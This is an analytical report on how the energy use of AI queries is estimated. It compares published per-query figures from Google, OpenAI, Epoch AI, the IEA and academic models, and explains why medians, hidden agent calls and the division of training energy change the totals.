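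Epoch AI's estimate is for a constructed example query, not a mean or median of real ones. With other defensible inputs, the same method gives estimates as low as 0.1 Wh or as high as 1 to 4 Wh. Attaching 10,000 tokens of text, roughly a long magazine article, raises the estimate to 2.5 Wh, and attaching 100,000 tokens raises it to almost 40 Wh.

### Google's measurement

Google could measure its own machines' power use, so it didn't need to estimate utilisation. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) listed every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that classify and route prompts. They measured the power drawn by the machines running those models, multiplied it by the time each machine was assigned to the job, and used the data centre's PUE to add its overhead. They divided the total by the number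 of prompts over the same period, which was at least a day. For May 2025, the result was 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt.

They also calculated the figure with the method used in many laboratory benchmarks, counting only the AI chips in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt.

| Part of the system | Full count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips on active machines | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
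| Processors and memory in the same servers | 0.06 Wh | left out |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh | left out |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | left out |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.10 Wh |

The full count is 2.4 times the narrow one for the same product in the same month. The narrow count samples only the most efficient sites, which lowers the chips' share from 0.14 to 0.10 Wh, a factor of 1.4. It also leaves out the rest of the system, which accounts for the other factor of 1.7. A per-query figure quoted without stating what it covers could be off by that much from this omission alone.

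Elsworth and colleagues give their functional unit as one AI computer in a data centre, which a life-cycle assessment would treat as part of the system boundary. They do not report the length of the median prompt or its answer, so their 0.24 Wh figure lacks the kind of token profile that the ITU and ETSI ask for.

Google's published median is one model's average energy per prompt, not the energy used by the middle prompt in a ranking of individual prompts. Google calculated the average for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that served the prompt at the halfway point. Suppose a small model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each, a larger one answers 30% at 1 Wh, and a reasoning model answers the rest at 5 Wh. The median by this method is 0.2 Wh, and it stays at 0.2 Wh if the reasoning model uses twice as much energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues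 chose the median because a few energy-intensive prompts pull up the mean, but calculating total energy use requires the mean.

The most quoted result in "Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale" is a 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. The paper attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines, which together make about 32. Some of the gain came from distillation, in which a large model trains a smaller one to do much of the same work. But because the reported median is one model's average, it can drop sharply in a month when the halfway prompt passes from a large model to a small one, even if neither model has become more efficient. Although that user's prompt does take less energy, the drop in the median is weaker evidence of how fast the total fell.

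Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 33 gives about 8 Wh for the median Gemini prompt in May 2024, well above de Vries's 3 Wh. OpenAI released GPT-4o that same month, and Epoch AI's model puts a GPT-4o query at 0.3 Wh. Perhaps Google's service did use more than twenty times as much energy per query as OpenAI's, since it had far fewer users and underused machines use more energy per query. Or Epoch AI's method, with its 2025 assumptions, underestimates energy use in 2024. Either way, a per-query figure applies to a particular date, and the 0.24 Wh figure is now a year and a half old.

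### OpenAI's 0.34 watt-hours and the outside models

The "30,000 homes" calculation used Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for "the average query", which he compared to running an oven for a little over a second (quoted in Willison, 2025). If "average" means the arithmetic mean over all ChatGPT queries, the figure is the right kind of number to multiply by a message count, and more suitable than Google's median. But Altman's post doesn't specify a model or period, or define "query", which could include image requests and long reasoning answers, or only plain text.

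Elsworth and colleagues concluded that nobody can compare Altman's figure with others. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, writes that she never gave it much weight by itself, but that Epoch AI's independent estimate of 0.3 Wh gives it more support. That support is modest, since Epoch AI's inputs allow anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. The figure is still plausible, and Altman had access to the meters when nobody outside OpenAI did, but he also had an interest in the number he reported.

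| Figure | Producer | How obtained | Which query | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 Wh | de Vries | Modelled from a guessed server count, or from a cost remark | Fleet average, ChatGPT, early 2023 | Cooling, training |
| 0.3 Wh | Epoch AI | Modelled from arithmetic per token | A "typical" 500-token answer from GPT-4o, early 2025 | Training, making the hardware |
| 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues | Measured | Average of the model serving the median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Training, outside networks, users' devices |
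| 0.34 Wh | Altman | Stated | "Average query", ChatGPT, June 2025 | Unknown |

The largest attempt by researchers outside the companies to cover many more models is *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), a preprint by Nidhal Jegham and colleagues. It estimates the energy use of dozens of models from public data on their speed and probable hardware. Such estimates depend on how many answers a server works on at once. A server that draws 10 kW uses 28 Wh in the ten seconds it might take to produce an answer. If it is working on 80 answers at once, each one accounts for 0.35 Wh, and if it is working on 20, each accounts for 1.4 Wh. An outsider can time the answer and look up the server's power rating, but only the operator knows how many answers were sharing the server, so a modeller has to assume a number.

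Measuring open models in a laboratory doesn't remove the problem, because the experimenter chooses how many requests share the chip. Elsworth and colleagues compared two benchmarks of the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The results were about 0.28 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt. The benchmarks differed in their assumptions and in what they counted. EcoLogits, a public calculator, gave a higher estimate of 1.8 to 7 Wh for an answer of only 50 tokens.

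### TokWatt: 134 estimates on one boundary

Bahi assembled TokWatt's 134 estimates from 13 sources in late October 2026. Researchers modelled 98 and measured 22, and the remaining 14 include doubled chip measurements and token counts multiplied by an energy factor. Each estimate has five flags, for the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle capacity, facility overhead and embodied burden. Each flag shows whether the source counted that component fully, partly, approximately or not at all, or did not say.

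Bahi then scales every estimate to the same boundary, the server plus the facility's overhead, without idle machines or hardware manufacture:

> harmonised energy = *f* × published energy
>
> *f* = 1.72 if the source counted the chips but not the rest of the server
>
> *f* = 1.13 if it counted the server but not the facility's overhead
>
> *f* = 1 otherwise

The 1.72 is Google's full count divided by the energy its chips used, which was 58% of the total. It therefore includes Google's idle machines, which the target boundary should exclude, though they are only a tenth of the total. The 1.13 is the typical PUE from the same database. Multiplying De Vries's 2.9 Wh, which left out cooling, by 1.13 gives 3.3 Wh.

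Google's two figures allow a test of the formula. Multiplying the narrow 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, 28% below the 0.24 Wh that Google measured with the full boundary. The formula corrects for missing components, but the narrow figure also came from unusually busy machines, and no fixed factor can correct for that. Laboratory measurements on fully loaded chips will be too low for the same reason.

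For the short chat answer, though, the formula hardly matters. Bahi leaves 110 of the 132 usable estimates unchanged, and without harmonisation the reference value is still 0.34 Wh. The choice of estimates matters much more. The 33 estimates for a short answer range from 0.032 Wh, for a small open model, to de Vries's 3.3 Wh, with a median of 0.45 Wh. Bahi takes the reference value from seven of them, all first-hand estimates from 2025 or 2026 for a major assistant's default model or for a generic large-scale service. That is a sensible rule for someone who wants to know about ChatGPT or Gemini, but it means that 0.34 Wh (range 0.16 to 0.99) describes an ordinary text answer from an efficient, busy service. Someone running a model on a half-empty server should expect a higher figure.

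The seven estimates include Altman's own 0.34 Wh, which partly explains why his figure matches Bahi's. But a Microsoft research team's model also gives 0.34 Wh, and dropping Altman's figure would move the median by a few hundredths of a watt-hour at most. Three of the seven come from Jegham and colleagues. The five closest estimates range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, and their agreement is the best evidence available that a plain chat answer in 2025 took a few tenths of a watt-hour. One of the five is a measurement, and three are models whose builders all had to guess how heavily the operators load their machines.

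There is much less evidence for answers that aren't short. Jegham and colleagues supply 91 of the 134 rows, including 9 of the 10 behind the reference value for a reasoning answer, which is 4.7 Wh with a range of 1.1 to 34. If their assumption about shared machines is wrong for reasoning models, that reference value is wrong too, and the one row from another source can do little to correct it. Twelve of the 19 reference values in the database rest on a single source.

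### Reasoning and agents

One of those twelve is the 150 Wh (range 60 to 290) for a task given to a coding agent. One analyst calculated it by multiplying the token counts in logs of his own work by estimates of energy per token. An agent rereads its accumulated notes and files at every step, and the service caches most of that text so that the model needn't process it from scratch. Bahi lists one set of factors, with 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 Wh per million read fresh and 39 Wh per million read from the cache.

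Suppose a task writes 20,000 tokens, reads 100,000 fresh ones and rereads 2 million from the cache. Writing uses 39 Wh, reading the fresh tokens uses another 39 Wh, and reading from the cache uses 78 Wh, for a total of 156 Wh. Cache reads account for half of that total, and no provider discloses how much energy they use. The climate analyst Zeke Hausfather, whose August 2026 estimates are in the database, varied the energy of a cached token between 1% and 25% of that of a fresh one. That range puts the total for this task between 86 and 273 Wh. For a whole coding session, the database has two estimates, 41 and 600 Wh, and its reference value of 321 Wh is their midpoint.

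The International Energy Agency took a different route. Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the agency's April report, started from the AI Energy Score, a benchmark that runs open models on identical chips. They give these values, for GPU electricity only:

| Task | GPU electricity |
|---|---|
| Text answer, medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh |
| Text answer, large model | 0.31 Wh |
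| Agent task, no reasoning | 1.14 Wh |
| Text answer with reasoning | 7.6 Wh |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 Wh |

The three text values are benchmark measurements. The IEA's analysts calculated the two agent values by taking a task of four to six model calls and scaling up the medium-sized model's energy use by the number of tokens. They describe the results as showing only the order of magnitude.

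All but one of the rows use the same model, a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1, whose energy use rises far more than average with reasoning. According to Fortune (2025), it used 50 Wh to answer 1,000 prompts with reasoning switched off and 7,626 Wh with it on, about 150 times as much. Across the 40 models in the benchmark, reasoning multiplied energy use by about 30 on average. At that ratio, the reasoning answer would take about 1.5 Wh and the reasoning agent about 10 Wh, a fifth of the IEA's figure.

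The benchmark also runs one prompt at a time, which Elsworth and colleagues expect to raise the energy per prompt above what a commercial service would use. But it counts only the GPUs, which lowers the figure. Ritchie allows for the rest of the data centre by doubling the 50 Wh to 100 Wh, and Google's ratio of 1.72 would give 86 Wh. Either result is near Bahi's 150 Wh, but the estimates don't really confirm each other, because a handful of model calls is a much smaller job than a coding task that rereads millions of tokens.

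Detail tends to be lost when others reuse the figure. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides from June, shows a single bar labelled "Agentic" on a scale that runs to 60 Wh. An agent without reasoning, at 1.14 Wh, would barely be visible on that scale.

### What operators have disclosed since

Companies have added very little since mid-2025. In the sources Bahi reviewed up to late October 2026, only Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI had published per-query figures for their own services. Mistral's life-cycle study gives emissions (1.14 grams of CO₂-equivalent) and water use for a 400-token answer, but not energy. Estimating the energy from the emissions would require guessing the carbon intensity of the electricity and the share of the emissions that came from making the hardware. None of the three companies has published energy figures for its agents,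 and Google's figure covers text prompts in one app.

Outsiders have therefore continued to model energy use. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models, which their owners don't release for others to run. According to its *CLEER Dashboard*, the group measured open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs, matched each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and estimated its energy per token from the measured curves. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) presents the results as relative energy intensities, which is probably the safest way to use them. The estimate will be misleading if a closed model is built differently from the open models it was matched to, and only the company that owns it could point that out.

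CLEER uses a wider boundary than Bahi, counting idle capacity and cooling and, in its emissions results, the manufacture of hardware and construction of buildings. By default it also assumes a PUE of 1.45, an average for US data centres, compared with 1.09 for Google's fleet. This makes its estimate for the same work on the same servers 33% higher than it would be with Google's value. CLEER also assigns every model the same number of tokens, so its estimates omit the extra energy used by a model that tends to write twice as much as its rivals.

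### All the world's searches, calculated twice

Two estimates of the electricity needed if every web search became a chatbot answer show how much these choices affect a large total. De Vries put it at 29.2 TWh a year for Google alone, about as much as Ireland uses. In 2026, the IEA put it at less than 4 TWh for all conventional searches.

| | de Vries, 2023 | Spencer and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
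| Searches per day | Up to 9 billion, Google only | 10 billion, all search engines |
| Energy per answer | 8.9 Wh | 1 Wh |
| Yearly total | 29.2 TWh | 3.65 TWh |

The difference between the two totals comes entirely from the energy per answer. The IEA's search volume is 11% larger than de Vries's, which alone would make its total larger. At the IEA's 10 billion searches a day, de Vries's energy per answer would give 32 TWh, almost nine times the IEA's total.

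De Vries calculated the 29.2 TWh a year from a server count, not by scaling up the well-known 3 Wh per query that appears in the same paper. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Google would need 512,821 servers to put a ChatGPT-like model into every search. De Vries multiplied that count by 6.5 kW and the hours in a year, then divided by the number of searches to get 8.9 Wh per search. That is three times the figure implied by SemiAnalysis's server count for ChatGPT on the same kind of machine. New Street Research estimated 400,000 servers, which gives 22.8 TWh a year. Multiplying 9 billion daily searches by 3 Wh would have given about 10 TWh a year.

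He presented the scenario as a worst case and thought it unlikely, because Nvidia could not have delivered the servers and they would have cost around $100 billion. In an interview for Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, he again treated the scenario as hypothetical, saying that in that case Google would need as much power as Ireland to run its search engine.

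The IEA's total is a true chained total that uses a round number for energy per answer. Spencer and colleagues started from the figures of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, all between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, and raised them to a "generous" 1 Wh to allow for heavier work such as reasoning and images. The agency's summary, however, describes the result as the electricity for "simple AI text queries". At 0.34 Wh per query, the total would be 1.2 TWh, so the summary's "less than 4" TWh is correct but a loose upper limit.

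Neither calculation includes searches that set off an agent. If each of the same 10 billion daily searches set off a reasoning agent, at the IEA's figure of 50 Wh, the GPUs alone would use about 180 TWh a year.

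## Can one query stand for all queries?

If each of the IEA's ten billion daily searches set off a reasoning agent instead of a simple answer, electricity use would rise about fifty-fold while the number of queries stayed the same.

A functional unit has to specify the amount and quality of a service, and "one query" specifies neither. A chatbot asked for the capital of Peru returns a line of text, while a coding agent asked to repair a program may work for an hour, reading files, running tests that fail and making corrections. Researchers also disagree about where a query ends. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft employees, uses the most common definition, one text prompt and its answer. Under that definition an agent's task is many queries, though a company that counts the messages people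 type would count it as one.

### What could replace the query

In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), all at Amazon, compare several other units for dividing a model's training emissions among its uses, but inference raises the same problem. They derive three criteria from ISO 14044. Operators must be able to measure the unit with their existing instruments. It should track the amount of computing used, so that heavy users carry a fair share. It should also allow comparisons across text, images and speech.

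| Unit | Measurability | Fairness (link to computing used) | Comparable across media | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | High | Weak | Yes | Requests differ 6- to 25-fold in complexity |
| Output token | High | Moderate | No | A short answer can follow heavy reasoning |
| Input and output tokens | High | Modest to strong | No | The same, and input length adds noise |
| Device-second (a second of one chip's time) | Moderate | Strong | Yes | Means little to users; hard to forecast |
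| Value (dollars, tasks or business results) | Low | Variable | Yes | Subjective, so companies' figures don't compare |

No unit does well on all three. Bashir and colleagues recommend tokens for text-only services and device-seconds for comparisons between companies or media, with a second unit reported alongside. They point out that transport studies have the same problem, because "per vehicle-kilometre" and "per passenger-kilometre" favour different vehicles.

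Tokens are easy to count because companies bill by them, and some publish totals. *BIRDS* (2026), a study of how running language models affects biodiversity, scales its per-token results to 100 trillion tokens a day using public traffic figures from Google and OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper by Bistline and colleagues at the carbon-accounting company Watershed, also uses tokens, with one million as its unit. A customer without token counts has to estimate emissions from its bill, which can give a very different result. In the white paper's example, the estimate for $100,000 spent on a leading model is 13.4 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent based on spending and 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes based on tokens.

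The work behind a token also varies. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), Zeke Hausfather counts 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks of his own work with the coding agent Claude Code. About 96% of them were cache reads, and the text he saw made up 0.4%. His central estimate is 170 kWh, or 53 Wh per million tokens. A plain chat exchange of about a thousand tokens, at Google's 0.24 Wh, uses 240 Wh per million. Applying that rate to his tokens would give about 770 kWh, 4.5 times his estimate. Applying 0.24 Wh to each of the 1,138 prompts he typed would give 0.27 kWh, about 1/600 of it. The ITU's unit counts prompt, generated and thinking tokens separately, which helps, but cached tokens would need their own count.

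A completed task is closer to what the user wanted. Bashir and colleagues group tasks with dollars and business results, and object that such units make a model look cleaner the more profitably its owner sells it. That objection is good against dollars but weaker against tasks with a clear pass mark. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) attribute the energy of every model call, tool call and retry to the user's goal, and check whether the final answer was right. In one of their examples, an agent failed a logic problem twice and finished on its third attempt, using 487 joules (about 0.14 Wh) over 21 model calls. Reporting energy per call would give 23 joules, and counting only the last attempt would give 159, about a third of the total.

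One study ran 11,621 goals with eight models. Choosing models by energy per successful goal instead of energy per submitted goal changed which model ranked first in 6 of 14 rankings. One small model, Granite 8B, finished all 30 goals in a tool-use test but got none of them right, so its energy per completed goal looked reasonable while its energy per successful goal was undefined. In 41 of 45 comparisons, an agent used more energy per success than a single model call did. The four exceptions were on a calculation that the model alone usually got wrong and the agent passed to a calculator. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) finds that energy use in software tasks generally rises with the complexity of the agent set-up, rarely with a matching gain in performance.

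Even when models are compared per token, the result can depend on the quality required. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (Wu, Hua and Ding, 2025) counts only tokens from answers that arrive fast enough for a human reader and score above a threshold on an automatic quality rating. With a low threshold, the smallest of three Qwen models (7 billion parameters) emitted the least carbon per qualifying token. With a high threshold, the largest (32 billion) emitted the least, and the smallest emitted more than 1.8 times as much because fewer of its answers qualified. These were single runs on one kind of task, but they show that calling one model greener than another requires specifying the quality level.

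So far nobody can build a national total from completed tasks. Panigrahy and colleagues measured only small models on single machines. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, suggests energy per successful task as the better measure but describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored. There is also no count of the tasks that a country's agents complete.

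The choice of unit matters less for a total than for a comparison. Any unit gives the right total if the energy figure is the mean for that unit and the count is of the same unit. Suppose users submit 100 goals at an average of 500 joules each, and 80 succeed. The energy per successful goal is 625 joules, and both 100 × 500 and 80 × 625 give 50,000 joules. Many published totals break both conditions by multiplying the energy of a typical model call, rather than the mean, by the number of messages people typed, rather than the number of calls.

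### Why a total needs the mean

The mean energy per query is the total divided by the number of queries, so multiplying it by the number of queries gives the total. The median is the energy of the middle query when all queries are ranked by energy use. Half of all queries use more, and the median is the same whether they use a little more or a thousand times more.

Energy use per AI query has a long upper tail, which is why Elsworth and colleagues published a median. A median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but a total also has to include the electricity used by the few heavy prompts.

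A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, is a common model for data of this shape. It needs only a median and a spread, the log standard deviation σ:

> mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)
>
> share of energy used by the top tenth = Φ(σ − 1.28)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. If we take Google's 0.24 Wh as the median and assume σ = 1.5, the mean is 0.24 × exp(1.125), or about 0.74 Wh. The top tenth of queries then use Φ(0.22), or about 59%, of the energy, and the lower half use only 7%. The σ is purely an assumption because Google has published no spread, and its 0.24 Wh is really the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

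At 2.5 billion queries a day, the median would give 219 GWh a year and the mean 675 GWh. The gap depends heavily on the assumed spread:

| Assumed σ | Mean, if the median is 0.24 Wh | Mean ÷ median | Energy used by the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 Wh | 1.6 | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0.74 Wh | 3.1 | 59% |
| 2.0 | 1.77 Wh | 7.4 | 76% |

Two modelling studies give a rough idea of the true σ. In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, the middle half of ordinary queries use between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.0. A model from Australia that also includes reasoning requests has a mean 2.7 times its median, which would require a σ of about 1.4. An assumed σ of 1.5 is therefore probably too high for plain chat and about right for a mix of chat and reasoning requests.

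### The calls behind a prompt

Even with a corrected median, a count of prompts can miss most of the model calls. Hausfather's 1,138 prompts led to just over 14,000 calls, about 12 per prompt, and used an average of 2.9 million tokens per prompt. He compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips. His log covers one heavy user, as he acknowledges, but a count of messages leaves out the extra calls for light users too.

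Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, put numbers on both problems. The two researchers, at Griffith University in Queensland, built a model called SULLEE that starts from a single request and works up to the yearly electricity behind a university's use of AI. For one request, it calculates:

> energy = server power × (input tokens × time per input token + output tokens × time per output token) × PUE × 1.31

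Each server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips and runs at 70% of its rated power. The time per token depends on how much arithmetic and memory traffic a model needs and how fast the chips can handle both. The 1.31 allows for demand that varies over the day, network equipment and spare machines.

The companies behind the leading closed models do not disclose their designs, so Garland and Heneghan represent every request with four equally weighted stand-ins based on the open models Mistral Large 3, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. They set the memory efficiency using six of Nvidia's public speed benchmarks, then tested their model on 13 others. It predicted speed to within a factor of two in 12 of the 13, which is decent evidence for its speed estimates but only indirect evidence for its energy estimates.

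Garland and Heneghan sort requests into six classes. They draw the length of each prompt and answer at random from a distribution for its class, and let the share of each class vary between simulated universities.

| Request class | Share of messages (assumed) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 20–40% | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh |
| Long document | 15–30% | 0.17 Wh | 0.32 Wh |
| Code completion | 5–10% | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh |
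| Answer drawing on retrieved documents | 10–25% | 0.46 Wh | 0.86 Wh |
| Reasoning | 12–25% | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh |
| Deep problem solving | 2–10% | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh |

If 30% of messages are general chat and 5% are deep problem solving, the problem solving uses about 3.5 times as much electricity as the chat. Over all the modelled requests, the median is 0.297 Wh and the mean is 0.797 Wh, and the tenth that use the most energy account for 58% of the total. Garland and Heneghan apply these figures to a Washington Post opinion piece by Dunn and Zhao, who wrote that asking a chatbot 100 questions takes about as much electricity as heating a burrito. A hundred requests at the median would use 29.7 Wh, but a hundred drawn at random from the modelled mix would use 79.7 Wh on average, enough to heat nearly three burritos.

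The second half of SULLEE estimates how many requests a university makes. It multiplies the number of students and staff by the share who use AI each week, the messages each user sends per week and the number of active weeks in a year. The 2026 estimate uses a range of 10 to 50 messages per user per week, with 30 most likely. This range is informed by reports of 34 a week at Virginia Tech and about 49 interactions per user at Cedarville University. Some messages start workflows that make further model calls, and some of those calls carry 3,000 to 50,000 extra tokens of retrieved text or tool results. Repeating the calculation with many random draws gives a mean and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

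There are three scenarios for a university of 20,000 students. In the first, set in 2026, people use AI largely on their own initiative, as Garland and Heneghan believe they do now. In the second, also set in 2026, the university supplies licences and training. In the third, set in 2030, people use agents heavily. The last four rows of the table follow from the published figures.

| | 2026, observed use | 2026, university-supported | 2030, high integration |
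|---|---|---|---|
| Messages typed per year | 17.2 million | 32.1 million | 64.6 million |
| Model calls per year | 19.4 million | 44.2 million | 140.2 million |
| Mean yearly electricity | 17.3 MWh | 53.9 MWh | 287.4 MWh |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 3.1–47.1 MWh | 9.8–144.8 MWh | 41.5–830.7 MWh |
| Median request × messages typed | 5.1 MWh | 9.5 MWh | 19.2 MWh |
| Shortfall factor | 3.4 | 5.7 | 15 |
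| – from skew (mean ÷ median) | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| – from extra calls, and from heavier ones | 1.13 × 1.12 | 1.38 × 1.53 | 2.17 × 2.57 |

Garland and Heneghan attribute the shortfall to skew and to the calls behind each visible prompt. The second effect has two parts, because agents add calls and those calls use more energy than the average request. For 2026, the factors for skew, number of calls and energy per call are 2.68, 1.13 and 1.12. Together they make the modelled total about 3.4 times the estimate based on the median, mostly because of skew. Multiplying the messages typed by the mean instead of the median would recover 79% of the modelled electricity in 2026 but only 18% in 2030, because agent workflows account for about 78% of the total in the 2030 scenario. Ordinary conversation falls from 87% of the total to about 20% over the same period.

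Much of this rests on assumptions. The chip specifications and speed benchmarks are public, and the message counts have some basis in real universities. But nobody has measured the mix of tasks, the number of workflows each message starts, the calls each workflow makes or the amount of text in those calls. Garland and Heneghan present the 2030 scenario as a stress test, not a forecast, and it assumes that efficiency stays at today's level. If serving a request became eight times as efficient by 2030, the 287.4 MWh would fall to about 36, still about twice the 17.3 MWh for observed use in 2026. Keeping the total at the 2026 level would take nearly a 17-fold improvement.

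The ranges are also wide. For 2026, the simple product of 5.1 MWh lies within the model's range of 3.1 to 47.1 MWh, although part of that range comes from uncertainty about how many messages people send, which would change the simple product as well. The factor of 3.4 compares one modelled average with one simple product, and it should not be used as a correction for any university, let alone for ChatGPT. It certainly should not be applied to Altman's 0.34 Wh, because if that figure really is a mean over all ChatGPT messages, it already includes the long tail and the hidden calls.

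The model's estimate could equally be too low. It leaves out training, hardware manufacturing, and the search engines and databases that agents call. In the 2030 scenario, each typed message uses about 4.4 Wh. If 3% of messages went to a coding agent, at Hausfather's estimate of about 150 Wh per prompt, they alone would add 4.5 Wh to the average message.

### Too high per query, too low in total

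Oviedo and colleagues put more weight on the opposite error. They simulate three open models of more than 200 billion parameters on servers with eight or ten Nvidia H100 chips. To calculate the energy per query, they multiply the server's power by the PUE and the number of output tokens, then divide by the number of tokens the server produces per second. They take that last number from Nvidia's benchmarks of fully loaded servers. Ordinary answers, with a median length of 300 tokens, use a median of 0.31 Wh, and the middle half use 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Long reasoning answers, with a median length of 5,000 tokens, use a median of 3.91 Wh.

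They compare these results with well-known public figures and conclude that estimates made outside production conditions are 4 to 20 times too high. The AI Energy Score benchmark, which runs one prompt at a time, gives about 1 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B after they adjust for numerical precision, against 0.09 Wh in their simulation. A 2025 IEA estimate comes to about 1.25 Wh for another open model, Mixtral 8x22B, against their 0.06 Wh. De Vries's 2.9 Wh for ChatGPT is nine times their 0.31 Wh. Unbatched requests explain the benchmark gaps well but de Vries's figure less well, since that figure came from a count of servers and described an older service.

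Other limits of the study make its estimates too low. It assumes that servers are always busy. It also holds speed constant for answers beyond 4,000 tokens, where real systems slow down, so it probably underestimates the longest answers. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the three models, the simulated median is 10.6 Wh, while a benchmark with answers of about 11,000 tokens gives 20.9 Wh on comparable hardware. Garland and Heneghan took their power setting, PUE range and factor of 1.31 from this study, so the agreement between their median of 0.297 Wh and the study's 0.31 Wh is weaker confirmation than it looks. They also apply the 1.31 to every request, whereas Oviedo and colleagues add it only to totals. Applying it to every request would raise the Microsoft median to 0.41 Wh.

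The totals in the Microsoft study also contain the other error, although the study does not present it that way. A billion ordinary queries a day at the median would use 0.31 GWh, but the simulation gives 0.73 GWh. Skew accounts for a factor of about 1.8, and the factor of 1.31 accounts for the rest. If one query in ten is long, the daily total rises to 1.7 GWh, 2.3 times as much. The long queries use about 60% of that electricity, but the median query rises only from 0.31 to roughly 0.36 Wh. A company that published its median every year could therefore report a small increase while its electricity use more than doubled. In the version published in the journal Joule, Oviedo and colleagues add that long queries use more electricity partly because a server can handle fewer of them at once.

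They expect better models, software and chips to offset much of this. With efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times, the mixed total falls to 0.8 GWh a day. Their most reassuring figure, around 1.2 TWh a year for 10 billion queries a day, depends on those gains and on there being no long queries. Without the gains it would be 2.7 TWh, or 6.2 TWh if one query in ten were also long.

Both errors can therefore be present in the same total, because they affect different things. Benchmarks without batching overstate the energy of a given piece of work. Multiplying a typical query by a count of messages understates how much work there was. For a billion queries a day in the Microsoft simulation, the old and new per-query figures miss in opposite directions:

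| Method | Ordinary queries only | One query in ten is long |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated total | 0.73 GWh | 1.7 GWh |
| De Vries's 2.9 Wh × 1 billion | 2.9 GWh, 4 times too high | 2.9 GWh, 1.7 times too high |
| Median of 0.31 Wh × 1 billion | 0.31 GWh, 2.4 times too low | 0.31 GWh, 5.5 times too low |

The billion queries in the table are model calls. If they were typed messages instead, and each led to 2.17 calls as in Garland and Heneghan's 2030 scenario, the mixed total would be about 3.7 GWh a day. Multiplying a billion messages by even the discredited 2.9 Wh would then give too low a total.

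## How much shared energy belongs to a query?

All the totals so far, simulated or chained, cover only the electricity that data centres use while models answer. They leave out the electricity used to train each model, run the experiments and failed attempts that come before the final version, make the chips, carry the answers over networks, and display them on users' phones and laptops. Most of this electricity is shared among a great many queries. Including it in a per-query figure requires a rule for dividing it up, and the choice of rule can change the figure far more than an error in measuring the servers' electricity use would.

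### One training run, many queries

For training, ETSI's rule comes down to a single division when the model serves only one product:

> training energy per query = total training energy ÷ all the queries the model ever answers

Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 310 GWh (0.31 TWh) to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The calculation starts from 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, which draw at most 700 watts each. It then allows for the rest of the hardware, for cooling and power conversion, and for an average draw of about three quarters of the maximum:

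> 246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

The chip-hours are the least certain part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's often vague public statements. By coincidence, the ChatGPT calculation also gives 310 GWh for a year of answers at Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each.

The number of queries Grok 4 will answer is even less certain, so both volumes in this table are hypothetical:

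| Hypothetical use of the model | Queries over its lifetime | Training energy per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion queries a day for six months | 183 billion | 1.7 Wh |
| 2.5 billion queries a day for two years | 1,825 billion | 0.17 Wh |

The training run is the same in both rows, but the training share is five times Altman's figure for answering a query at the lower volume and half that figure at the higher volume.

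A model's lifetime number of queries depends on future events, so a developer can't determine it with better instruments. A model goes out of use when a better one appears, often from a competitor. Bashir and colleagues list four commercial-era models that lasted between 13 months (Claude 2) and 25 months (GPT-4) before their developers replaced or retired them. Use can also jump during a model's life. ChatGPT's traffic rose 55% after the release of GPT-4o, and a rise of that size in lifetime queries cuts each query's share of training energy by about a third.

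Bashir and colleagues recommend publishing a provisional share, revising it every quarter or year, and reconciling it when the model retires. Suppose a developer expects the two-year case above and assigns 0.17 Wh to each query, but replaces the model after six months. By then it has assigned 78 GWh to queries, leaving 232 GWh unassigned. Spreading the full 310 GWh over the 456 billion queries the model received raises the share to 0.68 Wh, four times the published figure.

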